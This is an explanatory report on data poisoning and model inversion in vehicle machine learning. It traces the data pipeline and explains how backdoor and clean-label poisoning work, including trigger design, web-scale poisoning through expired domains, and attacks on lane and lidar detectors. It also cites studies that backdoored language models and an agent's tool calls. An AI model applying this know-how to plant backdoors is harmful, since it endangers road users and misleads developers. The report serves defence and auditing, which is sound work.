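# Data Poisoning, Model Inversion and Third-Party Security Audits of Machine Learning in Vehicles

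## Which parts of a car learn from data, and where could an attacker reach them?

A machine learning program acquires its behaviour from examples instead of from rules that a programmer writes. Cars now use such programs to recognise signs and pedestrians, predict what other traffic will do, monitor the driver and, in some designs, steer and brake. In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the examples so that the finished program misbehaves. In model inversion, an attacker works backwards from the finished program to the examples, which may include pictures of people and places. Carmakers and their suppliers test these systems themselves, but in a third-party security audit, specialists from outside the organisation that built the system examine it.

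### Models, weights and training data

A model is a mathematical function that takes in data, such as a camera image, and returns a prediction, such as "stop sign" with a confidence of 97 per cent. The prediction depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training means running an algorithm that updates these numbers until the function fits a list of sample cases, called the training data (Dede, Hamon and colleagues, *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 study from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre). In supervised learning, each sample has a label, the answer the model should give.

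Suppose x is an image, y its label and w the weights. Training searches for the w that makes the total error over all n examples as small as possible:

L(f(x₁; w), y₁) + L(f(x₂; w), y₂) + … + L(f(xₙ; w), yₙ)

Here f is the model and L measures how far its answer is from the label. Each example contributes one term to the sum, and both attacks rely on this. An attacker who changes some of the terms can shift the weights, and the weights may hold traces of individual examples.

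After training, the car runs the function on new images with the weights fixed, which engineers call inference. The rules of a neural network, the type of model behind most recent progress in computer vision, are implicit in its weights. An inspector who reads the program therefore learns little about how it will respond to a particular sign, whereas in conventional braking software an engineer can find the line of code that sets the braking distance.

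### The functions that use them

AI in driving is used mainly for image processing, according to *Automated driving as an AI application area*, an overview from BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency. Models classify traffic signs and detect lanes, pedestrians and other road users, a task called perception. The sensors used for perception differ a good deal between makers. In *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, Gupta and Passerone (2026) count 8 to 11 exterior cameras and no lidar (laser ranging) on Tesla's current hardware, and 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars on Waymo's sixth-generation robotaxi. Extra sensors help most when the system interprets each one's data separately and compares the results. If it merges the raw signals early, a disturbance in one can affect the combined data.

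Tracking software then follows each object from frame to frame, estimates its speed and heading, and predicts its path. Planning software chooses the car's own path. It may use classical route-finding algorithms, which need no training data, or reinforcement learning, which finds good sequences of actions through trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. In an end-to-end system, all the steps from sensor data to driving are trained together. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) describes this design as moving from research into large-scale deployment.

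The damage a wrong output can do depends partly on what comes after the model. The BSI notes that a model's output may control the steering, brakes and accelerator directly, or conventional software may process it first. That software can reject an absurd command but is less likely to catch a wrong but plausible one.

Other models process data from inside the cabin. A driver-monitoring model uses images from a cabin camera to estimate, for instance, whether the driver's eyes are on the road. A voice assistant converts speech into commands. A fault in the assistant is unlikely to cause a crash, but both systems process faces or voices, so a leak of training data is a more obvious concern for them than for a lane detector.

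### The route of one camera frame

If a BMW iX3 in Munich brakes hard to avoid a cyclist, BMW can collect video of the event, provided the customer has consented. BMW has been able to do this with customers' cars in Germany since 1 April 2026, and it plans to extend the programme across the European Economic Area. Typical events include a collision that the assistance system prevents during a motorway lane change, an intervention by the emergency brake, hard manual braking and a sudden swerve (BMW, 2026). The car records video from its exterior cameras and data from other sensors, along with its speed, heading and steering angle. BMW's *Video Data from Customer Vehicles* also lists location, and BMWBLOG reported a limit of 120 seconds per event.

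A car's camera can record a cyclist's face. BMW says the car obscures faces and number plates before upload "as far as technically possible", and that its servers delete the vehicle identification number on arrival. BMWBLOG reported instead that BMW obscures faces before an employee plays back a recording. The difference matters for model inversion because a model can leak a recognisable face only if one reached its training data. BMW's documents consistently place the blurring in the car, so that account is better supported, but "as far as technically possible" allows for faces the software misses.

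An attacker at this first step might not need to break into anything. The trigger events are public, so a person could in principle drive up to a doctored sign, brake hard and let the car upload the scene. But no particular clip is sure to reach the training set, and Gupta and Passerone judge that poisoning generally requires privileged access to a data or model pipeline. They also describe how someone could intercept a recording between the car and the server, then alter it or read it, including its location data. BMW cars connect to the internet through a virtual private network that BMW runs, which makes interception harder.

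Carmakers sometimes handle recordings together with other companies. BMW's data-protection page for the video programme names the chip company Qualcomm as a cooperation partner and gives a separate contact for its data protection officer. BMW and the parts supplier Valeo jointly answer complaints about data for BMW's parking test cars. By contrast, Tesla's *Fleet Validation Vehicle Privacy Notice* (2023) rules out sharing sensor data from Tesla-owned test cars with third-party service providers.

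**Selection.** Fleets produce far more video than anyone can use, so companies use software to select what to train on. The updated version of *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) puts Tesla's intake at over 9 billion miles of supervised driving by early 2026. According to the same paper, Waymo runs a "Critic" model over more than 100 million autonomous miles to flag poor driving, then feeds those cases into a simulator for further training. *Autonomous vehicle training & Tesla's data engine explained*, by the electronics distributor Arrow, describes how Tesla searched its fleet for bicycles mounted on cars after its network had trouble with one. An attacker with access to the selection software could poison the training data without forging any images, for example by discarding clips of cyclists who emerge from behind vans. An attacker who could read the search requests would also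 learn which situations the current model handles badly.

**Labelling.** A person or a program must now label the cyclist as a cyclist. CleanTechnica's *How Tesla's Autopilot Team Refines an Unfathomable Amount of Data* (2021) reported that Tesla employed its labellers in California, while many companies outsourced the work to cheaper countries. Even then, Tesla had more data than its staff could label. Ashok Elluswamy, its head of Autopilot software, described a pipeline in which algorithms in the company's data centre label clips of 45 seconds to a minute from customers' and engineers' cars. A dishonest labeller can mislabel the clips in their own queue, and can view or copy them. Automatic labelling greatly reduces the number of people who could do this, but a single change to the labelling program could corrupt the labels on every clip it processes.

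**Training.** The developer adds the clip to the training set and runs the training algorithm. Many developers begin with a pre-trained model, whose weights another organisation has already fitted to other data. In *DriveFoundry*, a driving project from the Chinese manufacturer Xiaomi, Yao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) thank the makers of Qwen, an open family of models, and the creators of a public driving dataset. They used these resources only for research and evaluation, so the paper doesn't show what runs in Xiaomi's cars, but it does show that one driving model can build on the work of multiple outside groups. The BSI considers poisoning more likely when developers use external data or pre-trained models, because the fault may already be present when they download them. An intruder at this step could also alter the training code or the weights, or copy both.

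Sometimes an outside organisation supplies the whole system. According to Vimal (2026), in *Hyundai eyes 2029 launch for Atria AI driving system*, Hyundai will first sell cars with Nvidia-based driving systems and then bring its own, Atria AI, into production in the second half of 2029. A carmaker that buys a model may not have its training data or a readable copy of its weights, and would then have to ask the supplier for anything an auditor wanted to see.

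Engineers validate a new model before release by testing it on examples that it did not encounter in training. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* contrasts Waymo, which relies first on simulation, with Tesla, which relies on events from its fleet. Simulated tests are easier to repeat exactly, but fleet tests cover more of what really happens on roads. Tesla has also run new versions in "shadow mode", where the model processes live data in customers' cars without controlling them. An attacker with access to the test set can edit it to hide a fault or read it to learn what the developer will not check. A well-made backdoor, a fault that appears only when a chosen signal is present, may pass validation without such access, because the model behaves normally on every test image that lacks the signal.

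**Release.** The carmaker sends the retrained model's weights to its cars over the air. An attacker who could forge an update could replace the model with their own. Anyone who owns one of the cars, including an attacker, also receives a copy of the weights, though probably an encrypted one.

### Four attacks that are easy to confuse

Timing and aim separate data poisoning and model inversion from each other, and from two more familiar threats.

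| Attack | When it acts | What the attacker does | What it damages first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Before or during training | Adds, alters or removes training examples | Integrity: the model gives wrong answers |
| Model inversion | Usually after training | Reconstructs training data from outputs, weights or internal signals | Confidentiality: private data leaks |
| Evasion | During use | Alters the input, for example with a sticker on a sign | Integrity |
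| Conventional intrusion | At any time | Exploits flaws in software, networks or passwords | Any of these, and availability |

Gupta and Passerone write poisoning as D′ = D ∪ Δ, where D is the developer's data and Δ is a set of injected, altered or mislabelled examples no larger than some limit ε. The attacker chooses Δ to make the trained model fail, while keeping D′ similar enough to D to pass the developer's data checks. An attacker usually needs broad access to the data to degrade the model's performance on all inputs, but can make it fail on a few chosen inputs with only a small number of well-chosen examples. The US standards agency NIST (2025) treats indiscriminate poisoning as an attack on availability, because a model that is wrong about everything is effectively unusable.

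Evasion and poisoning can look identical from the roadside. In the BSI's example of evasion, a small disturbance to the image makes a model trained on clean data read a stop sign as a 100 km/h limit. In its example of poisoning, the attacker puts falsely labelled images of signs bearing a yellow sticky note into the training data, and the trained model later misreads signs that carry such a note. An investigator who found a misread sign with something stuck to it would have to examine the training data and the weights to tell which attack had taken place. Cleaning the sign ends an evasion attack, but the backdoor left by poisoning remains in every car that runs the model.

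*AI Cybersecurity in the Automotive Ecosystem*, a presentation by Wallace Ruiz for the testing company DEKRA, describes the classic model inversion procedure. The attacker repeatedly adjusts a model's input to raise the model's confidence in its output, until the input resembles part of the training set. In membership inference, the attacker tries only to find out whether a particular record, such as one person's photograph, was in the training data. Attackers can also attempt inversion during training. In federated learning, cars keep their recordings and send only model updates to a server, but an attacker who obtains those updates can try to reconstruct the recordings.

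Conventional intrusion belongs to ordinary cybersecurity, so NIST leaves it out of its classification of machine-learning attacks. In practice, though, intrusion often makes those attacks easier. An attacker with a stolen password for a storage server can poison the data on it, and one who steals a weights file can invert the model more easily. If the company has already trained on corrupted data, then after fixing the break-in it must still find the bad examples and retrain, or go back to an earlier version that it has reason to trust.

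### Access, and why deployment changes it

Security researchers classify attacks by how much access the attacker has to the model. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, while one with white-box access also has the weights and the code. NIST's definition of white-box also includes the training data. That suits the study of worst cases, but an attacker who already had the data would have nothing to recover by model inversion. Grey-box access falls in between, as when an attacker knows the model's architecture but not its weights.

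A driving model has to work without a reliable connection, so its weights sit in a computer that the customer owns and can take apart. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep the weights there and limit each user's queries. Researchers have recovered network structures and weights from embedded chips by measuring signals such as power consumption. An owner who did this to a car's computer would go from black-box to white-box access, and Gupta and Passerone point out that an attacker can reuse one extracted model against other vehicles. Even without extracting the model, an owner can hold printed signs in front of the camera and note what appears on the dashboard. This reveals far less than a web service that returns exact confidence scores, but the carmaker may never detect it.

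A car's models also change after it is sold. In May 2026, BMW began sending a new AI voice assistant to older compatible cars by software update (MarkLines, *BMW announces model updates for Summer 2026*, 2026). Each round of retraining brings in new recordings, new labels and perhaps a new pre-trained model, any of which an attacker could poison. A security test therefore covers the version tested, but not necessarily the next one. For this reason, Dede and colleagues recommended that developers check models and data throughout their working life instead of once during development.

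## How does poisoned training data plant a fault in a model?

Training adjusts a model's weights to minimise the total error, or equivalently the average error, over all the training examples, regardless of where each example came from. If a dishonest labeller marks a stop sign as a speed limit, training adjusts the weights to fit that label just as it does for the honest ones.

Let p be the poisoning rate, the share of examples that the attacker controls. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, split the average into two parts. In slightly simplified notation, training now minimises

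(1 − p) × L_clean(w) + p × L_poison(w)

where L_clean is the average error on the honest examples and L_poison the average error on the attacker's. At p = 1%, the honest examples still carry 99% of the weight, so one might expect them to drown out the poison. But at the best weights for clean data, L_clean is at the bottom of a valley, and a small step in any direction barely raises it. L_poison usually slopes at that point, so the poison determines which way the weights move.

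Halder and colleagues prove that if the error varies smoothly and the valley has a well-defined floor, the weights shift roughly in proportion to p, while the error on clean data rises only in proportion to p². For p = 0.01, p² is 0.0001. In their own language-model training runs, however, the damage grew as a fractional power of p, and the power changed with the model's size and the length of training. The square law helps explain why a little poison can do so little visible harm, but engineers can't use it to calculate the damage to a particular model.

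### Three aims

The crudest attacks try to make the model worse at everything. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) cite an earlier experiment in which altering 3% of the training set cut test accuracy by 11%, even against strong defences. They consider such attacks easy to detect because an ordinary accuracy test exposes them. Large networks also resist them fairly well, because they can memorise the bad examples and still perform well on clean data, as Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) point out in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*. A carmaker that measured a sharp drop in accuracy would presumably hold back the release, so this kind of attack is more likely to cause delay and expense than a crash.

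An attacker may instead want the model to get one chosen input wrong. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) added three poisoned image-caption pairs to a dataset of 3 million, and the trained model gave a chosen picture the wrong label in 40% of trials. This suits an attacker who wants a face-recognition system to misidentify one photograph, but it is less useful against a car, which never records exactly the same image of a sign twice.

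A backdoor works on any input that carries the trigger, so the attacker can decide after the car is on sale where and when to use it. Turner and colleagues measure its success only on test inputs that do not already belong to the attacker's chosen class. If the attacker wants the model to read other signs as speed limits, correctly reading a real speed-limit sign does not count as a success.

### The sticky note on the stop sign

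The standard example is *BadNets* (2017), in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg started with 8,612 US traffic-sign images and a network that located signs and sorted them into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They copied training images of stop signs and pasted a yellow square onto each sign, scaled to look the size of a Post-it note. They changed the labels from "stop" to "speed limit", added the copies to the dataset and trained the network. They then repeated the experiment with a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower instead of the square.

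| Network in the experiment by Gu and colleagues | Accuracy on clean signs, average | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Marked stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean data | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The averages hardly differ, and the flower network's is higher than the clean network's. But the bomb network scored 12 percentage points lower than the clean one on speed-limit signs. A developer who compared it class by class with an earlier, unpoisoned version could have noticed a problem without knowing that a trigger existed.

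The square covers some of the sign, but this explains only a small part of the failure. When Gu and colleagues ran a version of the attack in which marked signs of every type received a random wrong label, the clean network read 82.0% of the marked signs correctly and the poisoned network 1.3%. They also stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it. The poisoned network labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence. One photograph can't give a success rate, but it shows that a trigger pasted in by computer can also work as a physical object.

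The attacker in *BadNets* trains the network for a customer, and so could also change the training settings or the finished weights. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, lists tampering with the model itself as a separate attack, called model poisoning. A dishonest labeller at a carmaker would have less power than the attacker in *BadNets*.

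### Why the network takes the shortcut

A poisoned image shows a red octagon and a yellow square, but its label is "speed limit". Many correctly labelled images show the same octagon with the label "stop", so the octagon alone cannot predict the false label. The square predicts it reliably because it appears in every poisoned image, always with that label. The easiest way for the network to reduce its total error is to keep what it has learned about octagons and add an exception for the square. The exception is also easy to learn, since the square looks much the same each time. Turner and colleagues add that the usual training algorithm responds most strongly to examples that the model currently gets wrong. A falsely labelled image therefore has a large effect on the weights until the network has learned the trigger.

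A very simple model shows why clean accuracy survives. Suppose the model computes a score for "speed limit" as

score = w·x + v·t

where x describes the sign and t is 1 if the image contains a yellow square and 0 if it does not. In every honest image t is 0, so v·t is 0 whatever the value of v. The honest data put no limit on v, and the poisoned images alone determine it. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove a general version of this for linear models. If the trigger lies in a direction in which clean data do not vary, the poisoned and clean models give identical answers on clean data.

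Gu and colleagues came close to this ideal with handwritten digits. Their trigger was a bright pixel in a corner that was dark in all the clean images, and the error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, a 2026 comparison of simple classifiers, backdoors succeeded on at least 96.7% of triggered images, and the largest loss of clean accuracy was 3.3 percentage points, at a poisoning rate of 20%. Some real road signs, however, do have yellow stickers on them, and each correctly labelled example pushes v back towards 0, so an attacker has reason to choose a trigger that rarely appears in the training data.

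Gu and colleagues also saw the exception inside the traffic-sign networks, where three groups of neurons became active only when the trigger was present.

### Poison with correct labels

Anyone who looked through the poisoned *BadNets* images would find stop signs labelled as speed-limit signs. In clean-label poisoning, every image has the label a careful reviewer would give it.

Turner and colleagues tried the obvious way to poison data without changing its labels, which is to add a trigger only to images that already belong to the target class. It failed because the network could recognise the objects without the trigger, so training did little to make it rely on the trigger. Even with 25% poisoning, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one class.

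They then made the objects harder to recognise. Starting from an image x with the correct label y, they searched for an altered image x′ that

maximises L(f(x′; w), y), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ

Here f is a separate model that the attacker already has, and δ is small enough that the picture still looks right to a person. They put the trigger on the altered image and kept its true label. The alteration made the object's usual features unreliable, so the trigger was again the easiest thing to learn. To attack a sign reader this way, someone would take photographs of real speed-limit signs, alter them slightly and add a yellow square. A reviewer would see correctly labelled speed-limit signs with yellow stickers on them. After training, the same sticker on a stop sign would push the model towards "speed limit".

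Shafahi and colleagues used correct labels to attack one chosen image, with no trigger at all. They created the poison by finding an image x that minimises

‖g(x) − g(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where g(x) is the network's internal description of an image just before the final classification, t is the target image and b is an ordinary image from another class. The second term keeps x looking like b, so a reviewer gives it b's label. The first makes its internal description resemble that of t. When the network learns to put x in b's class, it tends to put t there too.

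An attack with a single poisoned image succeeded in all 1,099 trials on a network that distinguished dogs from fish, and average accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. The conditions favoured the attacker because the researchers retrained only the last layer, which had more adjustable weights than there were training images and so could fit every one of them. When they retrained all the layers of a different network, the attack needed about 50 poisoned images and succeeded at most 60% of the time. A carmaker that adapts a pre-trained model may be closer to either case, depending on how many layers it retrains.

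An attacker does not need to know the exact network. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019), poisons that made up 1% of the training set succeeded more than half the time against networks the attacker had not seen. However, according to the overview of earlier work in *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), clean-label (correctly labelled) backdoors need a higher poisoning rate than mislabelled ones and still succeed less often.

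### An illustrative case with 200,000 images

In a hypothetical example, a developer has 200,000 images of road signs, including 20,000 of stop signs. An attacker adds a yellow square to 1,000 of the stop-sign images and changes their labels to "speed limit", which gives a poisoning rate of 0.5%.

Let the error L be minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label, a common choice. Partway through training, the model gives the right label a probability of 95% on a typical honest image, an error of about 0.05. On a poisoned stop sign it gives "speed limit" a probability of 0.7%, an error of about 5. The contributions to the average are then:

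- honest images: 0.995 × 0.05 ≈ 0.050
- poisoned images: 0.005 × 5 = 0.025

The poisoned images, one in 200, now cause a third of the total error. Calling every stop sign a speed limit would fit them but misclassify 19,000 correctly labeled stop signs. Learning to associate the yellow square with the speed limit label removes almost all of the 0.025 that the poisoned images add to the error, and adds almost no error on other images.

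The developer tests the finished model on 20,000 new images, none with a yellow square. It classifies 97.9% correctly, compared with 98.0% for a model trained on clean data, and a different random choice of test images could easily change the result by as much. The attacker then tries 500 stop signs with yellow squares, and the model classifies 475 of them as speed limit signs, an attack success rate of 95%. A validation set ten times as large would still not reveal the backdoor if it contained no yellow squares.

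Looking at the training images would help more. If 0.5% of them are poisoned, the chance of finding no poison in a random sample of 100 is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. In a sample of 1,000, the chance falls below 1%, and a reviewer should see about five poisoned images. Five stop signs labelled as speed limits would probably make the reviewer suspicious. If the attacker had used clean-label poison, the reviewer would see five correctly labelled signs with stickers and might well approve them.

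### How much poison is enough?

Researchers long stated the amount of poisoned data an attack needs as a percentage of the training set, which made large datasets seem safe. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that controlling a small percentage of a large dataset could be cheap. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. When a website's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and serve different pictures from the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that they could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60.

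They tested the effect on their own copy of the dataset. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. They also searched two datasets for signs of such an attack and found none. A carmaker that trains only on its own recordings avoids this attack, but a pre-trained vision model it downloads may have been exposed to it.

The percentage of poisoned data may also be the wrong measure of how much an attacker needs. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger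 when their training text included 250 of these documents, but not when it included 100. The largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

A possible reason, based on the v·t argument, is that clean documents without the trigger do little to undo what the model learned from poisoned ones. A larger dataset dilutes the poison at each step of training, but it also means more steps, so the model still processes every poisoned document. Souly and colleagues suspect that the number of successive updates on poisoned data matters, because they needed more poison when they concentrated it in a few batches.

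Some attacks need more than 250 poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) tested a backdoor that makes a software agent issue a hidden command to one of its tools. Over 161 training runs, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but no run with fewer than 750 succeeded, and success became common only from about 1,000. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that the share determined success in a subtler attack, which gave a language model a hidden bias in favor of a chosen subject. In that attack, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. This may be because the main attack had no trigger, so clean examples could counteract the poison directly.

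The near-constant number of poisoned examples may not carry over to driving models. A text trigger is the same each time, while a sticker changes in size, angle and brightness as a car approaches, so a model may need more examples to learn it. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) tested models that learn control tasks by imitation and found that, at the same poisoning rate, a patch of random noise gave the attacker weaker control than a plain red one. Producing gibberish is also simpler than a planned swerve, which lasts several seconds and depends on the surrounding traffic, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether complex behaviours need more data.

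It is unclear how to count poisoned examples in video. At ten frames a second, a 45-second clip contains 450 nearly identical images, which might act as 450 examples or as something closer to one. Many vision experiments can't show whether the number of poisoned examples or their share matters, because they vary the amount of poison in a dataset of fixed size, so both rise together. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), for example, poisoning 1% of the data implanted backdoors in a model that answers questions about images, but poisoning 0.1% did not. Carlini and Terzis did vary the size of an image dataset, and found that 300 poisoned images worked about equally well among 50,000 images as among 3 million, whereas 75 lost their effect in datasets of more than a million. So the rule can hold for images, at least above some minimum, but they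 used a digital patch as the trigger and did not test a driving model.

Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. A carmaker would get this benefit only if the later data contained no poison. If it retrains on its old recordings plus some new ones, it may reinstall the backdoor each time.

### Controls before and during training

In *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, BSI specialists Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020) concluded that a determined attacker may get round any single published defence, and that developers therefore need several. Some defences are applied before training, when removing poisoned data is much cheaper than replacing a model already in cars.

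A developer can start by keeping provenance records, which show where each clip came from, who or what labelled it and which software changed it. If a labeller turns out to be dishonest, the developer can remove the clips that person labelled and keep the rest of the dataset. Berghoff and colleagues also recommend examining automatic labelling programs and checking random samples of their labels. But a clip can be poisoned even if its record is accurate, for example when someone puts a doctored sign beside a road and a customer's car films it.

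Signing a dataset protects it after collection. The publisher computes a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the list of hashes with a secret key. The developer recomputes the hashes before training. Carlini and colleagues recommended hashes against the expired-domain attack, and the publishers of six of the ten datasets they had examined followed their advice. However, harmless changes such as resizing an image also change its hash, so a strict check throws away good data. People may also skip the check. Nearly all the independent programs for downloading two older face datasets ignored the hashes supplied with them. A signature also cannot reveal poison that was in the files before the publisher signed them.

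Outlier filtering examines the content itself. *TraceGuard* (2026) argues for it on the grounds that poison has to change what the model learns, so an attacker who hides that change also weakens the attack. Turner and colleagues tried a basic filter on 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned and mislabelled. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and inspected the 300 images whose labels it gave the lowest probability. About 20 were poisoned, whereas a random 300 would contain fewer than one on average. This was enough to show that something was wrong, but about 80 poisoned images remained, so an engineer who deleted only the 300 inspected images might still train a backdoored model.

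Filters do worse when the poisoned examples have correct labels. In *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024), a study whose datasets included German traffic signs, a standard outlier test could not separate clean-label poison from unpoisoned images. Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences that inspect or alter the data, and none reliably stopped their attack. That result is somewhat weaker evidence against outlier filters, because all the examples in the main experiments were poisoned and a filter had no unpoisoned majority to compare them with. The method in *RPP* (2026) is mathematically guaranteed to detect poisoning, but only for triggers above a certain size. With driving data, a filter that removes unusual images will also remove some of the rare events that developers search their fleets for.

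A developer using a pre-trained model may have no training data to filter, but can compare the file's hash with the publisher's, test the model on their own images and retrain it on data they trust. A matching hash shows only that the file is the one the publisher released. Gu and colleagues showed how the other two checks can fail by retraining the final layers of a backdoored US sign network on clean Swedish signs. The new network was 74.9% accurate on clean Swedish signs, against 72.7% for one built from a US network without a backdoor, so a developer choosing by accuracy would have picked the backdoored one. On signs with the trigger, its accuracy was 61.6%, against 70.2% for the other network, because retraining had weakened the backdoor without removing it.

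In federated learning, a server that averages the cars' model updates is easy to manipulate. If four cars send changes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 for one weight, and a hacked car sends 50, the average is 10.8. The median is still 1.0, so the hacked car has little effect on a server that uses medians. Limiting the size of each update also reduces its influence. These methods, known as robust aggregation, may also discount updates from cars that haven't been hacked but drive in unusual conditions, such as the few that drive on snow. They apply only to federated learning, so they wouldn't protect a programme like BMW's, which uploads video.

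These methods assume that the poison comes from a minority of dishonest participants. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a language-model study in which the attacker instead spread poisoned data among honest participants. With less than 10% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 85% of the time, and defences against malicious participants failed to detect it. The equivalent on the road would be a doctored sign at a busy junction. Thousands of uncompromised cars would film it and send in similar updates, and the median would then include the poison.

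## How well has poisoning worked against driving models?

Most of the attacks described so far made a network mislabel an image. Driving models usually have to produce more complicated outputs, such as the curve of a lane, a box around a car or a steering command. To poison one, an attacker has to supply false answers of the same kind, such as a lane that bends left where the road bends right. Researchers have done this for several driving tasks since 2022 and have often reported high success rates. But they define success differently in almost every experiment, and very few of the experiments put a poisoned model in control of a moving vehicle.

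### Lane detection

A lane detector marks the edges of the lanes in a camera image, and the car steers between them. Han, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, poisoned four detectors of different designs, using a particular arrangement of traffic cones as the trigger. They added the cones to between 20 and 100 of the 3,626 training images in TuSimple, a public set of highway images, and redrew the lane edges in those images to lead the wrong way.

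Lane detectors output lines rather than categories, so Han and colleagues measured the angle between the correct direction of travel and the direction that the detected lanes implied. On 50 test images with the trigger, the clean detectors were off by 0.8 to 3.1 degrees on average, and the poisoned ones by 18.5 to 25.7 degrees. Without the trigger, clean and poisoned detectors performed almost identically. On three of the four detectors, 20 poisoned images (0.55% of the set) were nearly as effective as 100. The researchers calculated the angle within the camera frame, so it does not translate directly into how sharply a car would turn.

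Han and colleagues also made poisoned images that a reviewer would pass. Developers usually shrink images before training. These images looked ordinary at full size, with correct lane edges and no cones, but shrinking them produced quite different images that contained cones. The resulting errors were 21 to 35 degrees. An engineer who inspected the shrunken images would have found the cones, but reviewers normally look at the originals.

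Finally, they put poisoned models on two vehicles, an unmanned ground vehicle and a Baidu Apollo development car. In one test, the ground vehicle misidentified a right-hand bend as a left-hand one, turned left and hit trees. This came closest to a real crash of all the experiments in this section. The researchers documented these runs with pictures and videos but did not report a success rate over repeated drives.

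A reviewer might become suspicious if the same odd arrangement of cones appeared in many images. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) therefore used an image generator to add patches of mud or small cones that matched the surrounding road. The team, which included researchers from the Chinese carmaker Changan, poisoned 10% of the training images and tried three kinds of false label, in which the lanes vanished, shifted sideways or rotated.

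With mud as the trigger, the average success rate across the four detectors ranged from 81% to 95% on TuSimple and from 67% to 76% on CULane, a larger dataset with complex city scenes. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 3.1 percentage points. For the shifted and rotated lanes, the success rate is the share of points along the lanes that landed close to where the attacker wanted them, not the share of images on which the attack worked. Some of the lower figures are therefore more worrying than they look. The LaneATT detector scored 74.2% for shifted lanes on CULane, the same as its accuracy on ordinary images. With mud on the road, it drew lanes where the attacker wanted them about as precisely as it normally drew the real ones.

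The attack was weaker outdoors. Liao and colleagues placed real cones on four closed roads and took 100 photographs by day and night. The poisoned LaneATT detector scored 57% on these photographs, and 45% to 49% after they added artificial rain, blur or obstructions. They had not trained the detector on images from those roads, which probably explains part of the drop. They did not use the detector's outputs to steer a vehicle.

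### Lidar

A lidar sensor produces a point cloud, a set of points that each record where a laser pulse bounced back and how brightly. A detector then draws a three-dimensional box around each car or pedestrian. An attacker's obvious aim is to hide a car from the vehicle behind it, for instance to stage a rear-end collision for insurance money.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues published the first such attack in 2022, in *Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*. Their trigger was a large everyday object on a car's roof, and in the poisoned scans they deleted the car's bounding box. With 14% of the training set poisoned, the detector missed 92% of the cars that carried the trigger, and with 2% poisoned it still missed more than half. Poisoning also lowered the detection rate for ordinary cars by up to 7 percentage points. Two other detectors missed fewer of the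 cars with the trigger, 63% and 83%.

The researchers then mounted a lidar on a real car and drove it towards a parked sedan, from 30 metres away to 5 metres. Depending on the object and the version of the attack, the detector missed the sedan in 89% to 97% of the scans. The 187 scans came from repeated approaches to the same car, so they are weaker evidence than 187 separate encounters would be. The researchers also drove the car themselves, so they tested detection but not braking.

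When Zhang, Zhu and colleagues replaced the backdoor's original trigger object with a suitcase or a cardboard box, the detector still missed the sedan in about three-quarters of the scans. On the road, a backdoor that responds to such varied objects could hide an ordinary car with luggage on its roof. It would also be easier to discover, because a developer whose test data included cars with loaded roofs might notice that the detector kept missing them.

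A large object on a roof is easy to notice, but a small one reflects few laser pulses. Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025), in *MOBA*, therefore used a small panel that reflects the laser unusually well and disguised it as an ordinary sign on the back of a car. For the training data, they simulated how bright the panel would appear and how its points would thin out with distance. They then tested the poisoned detectors on about 500 real recordings of a car carrying the panel.

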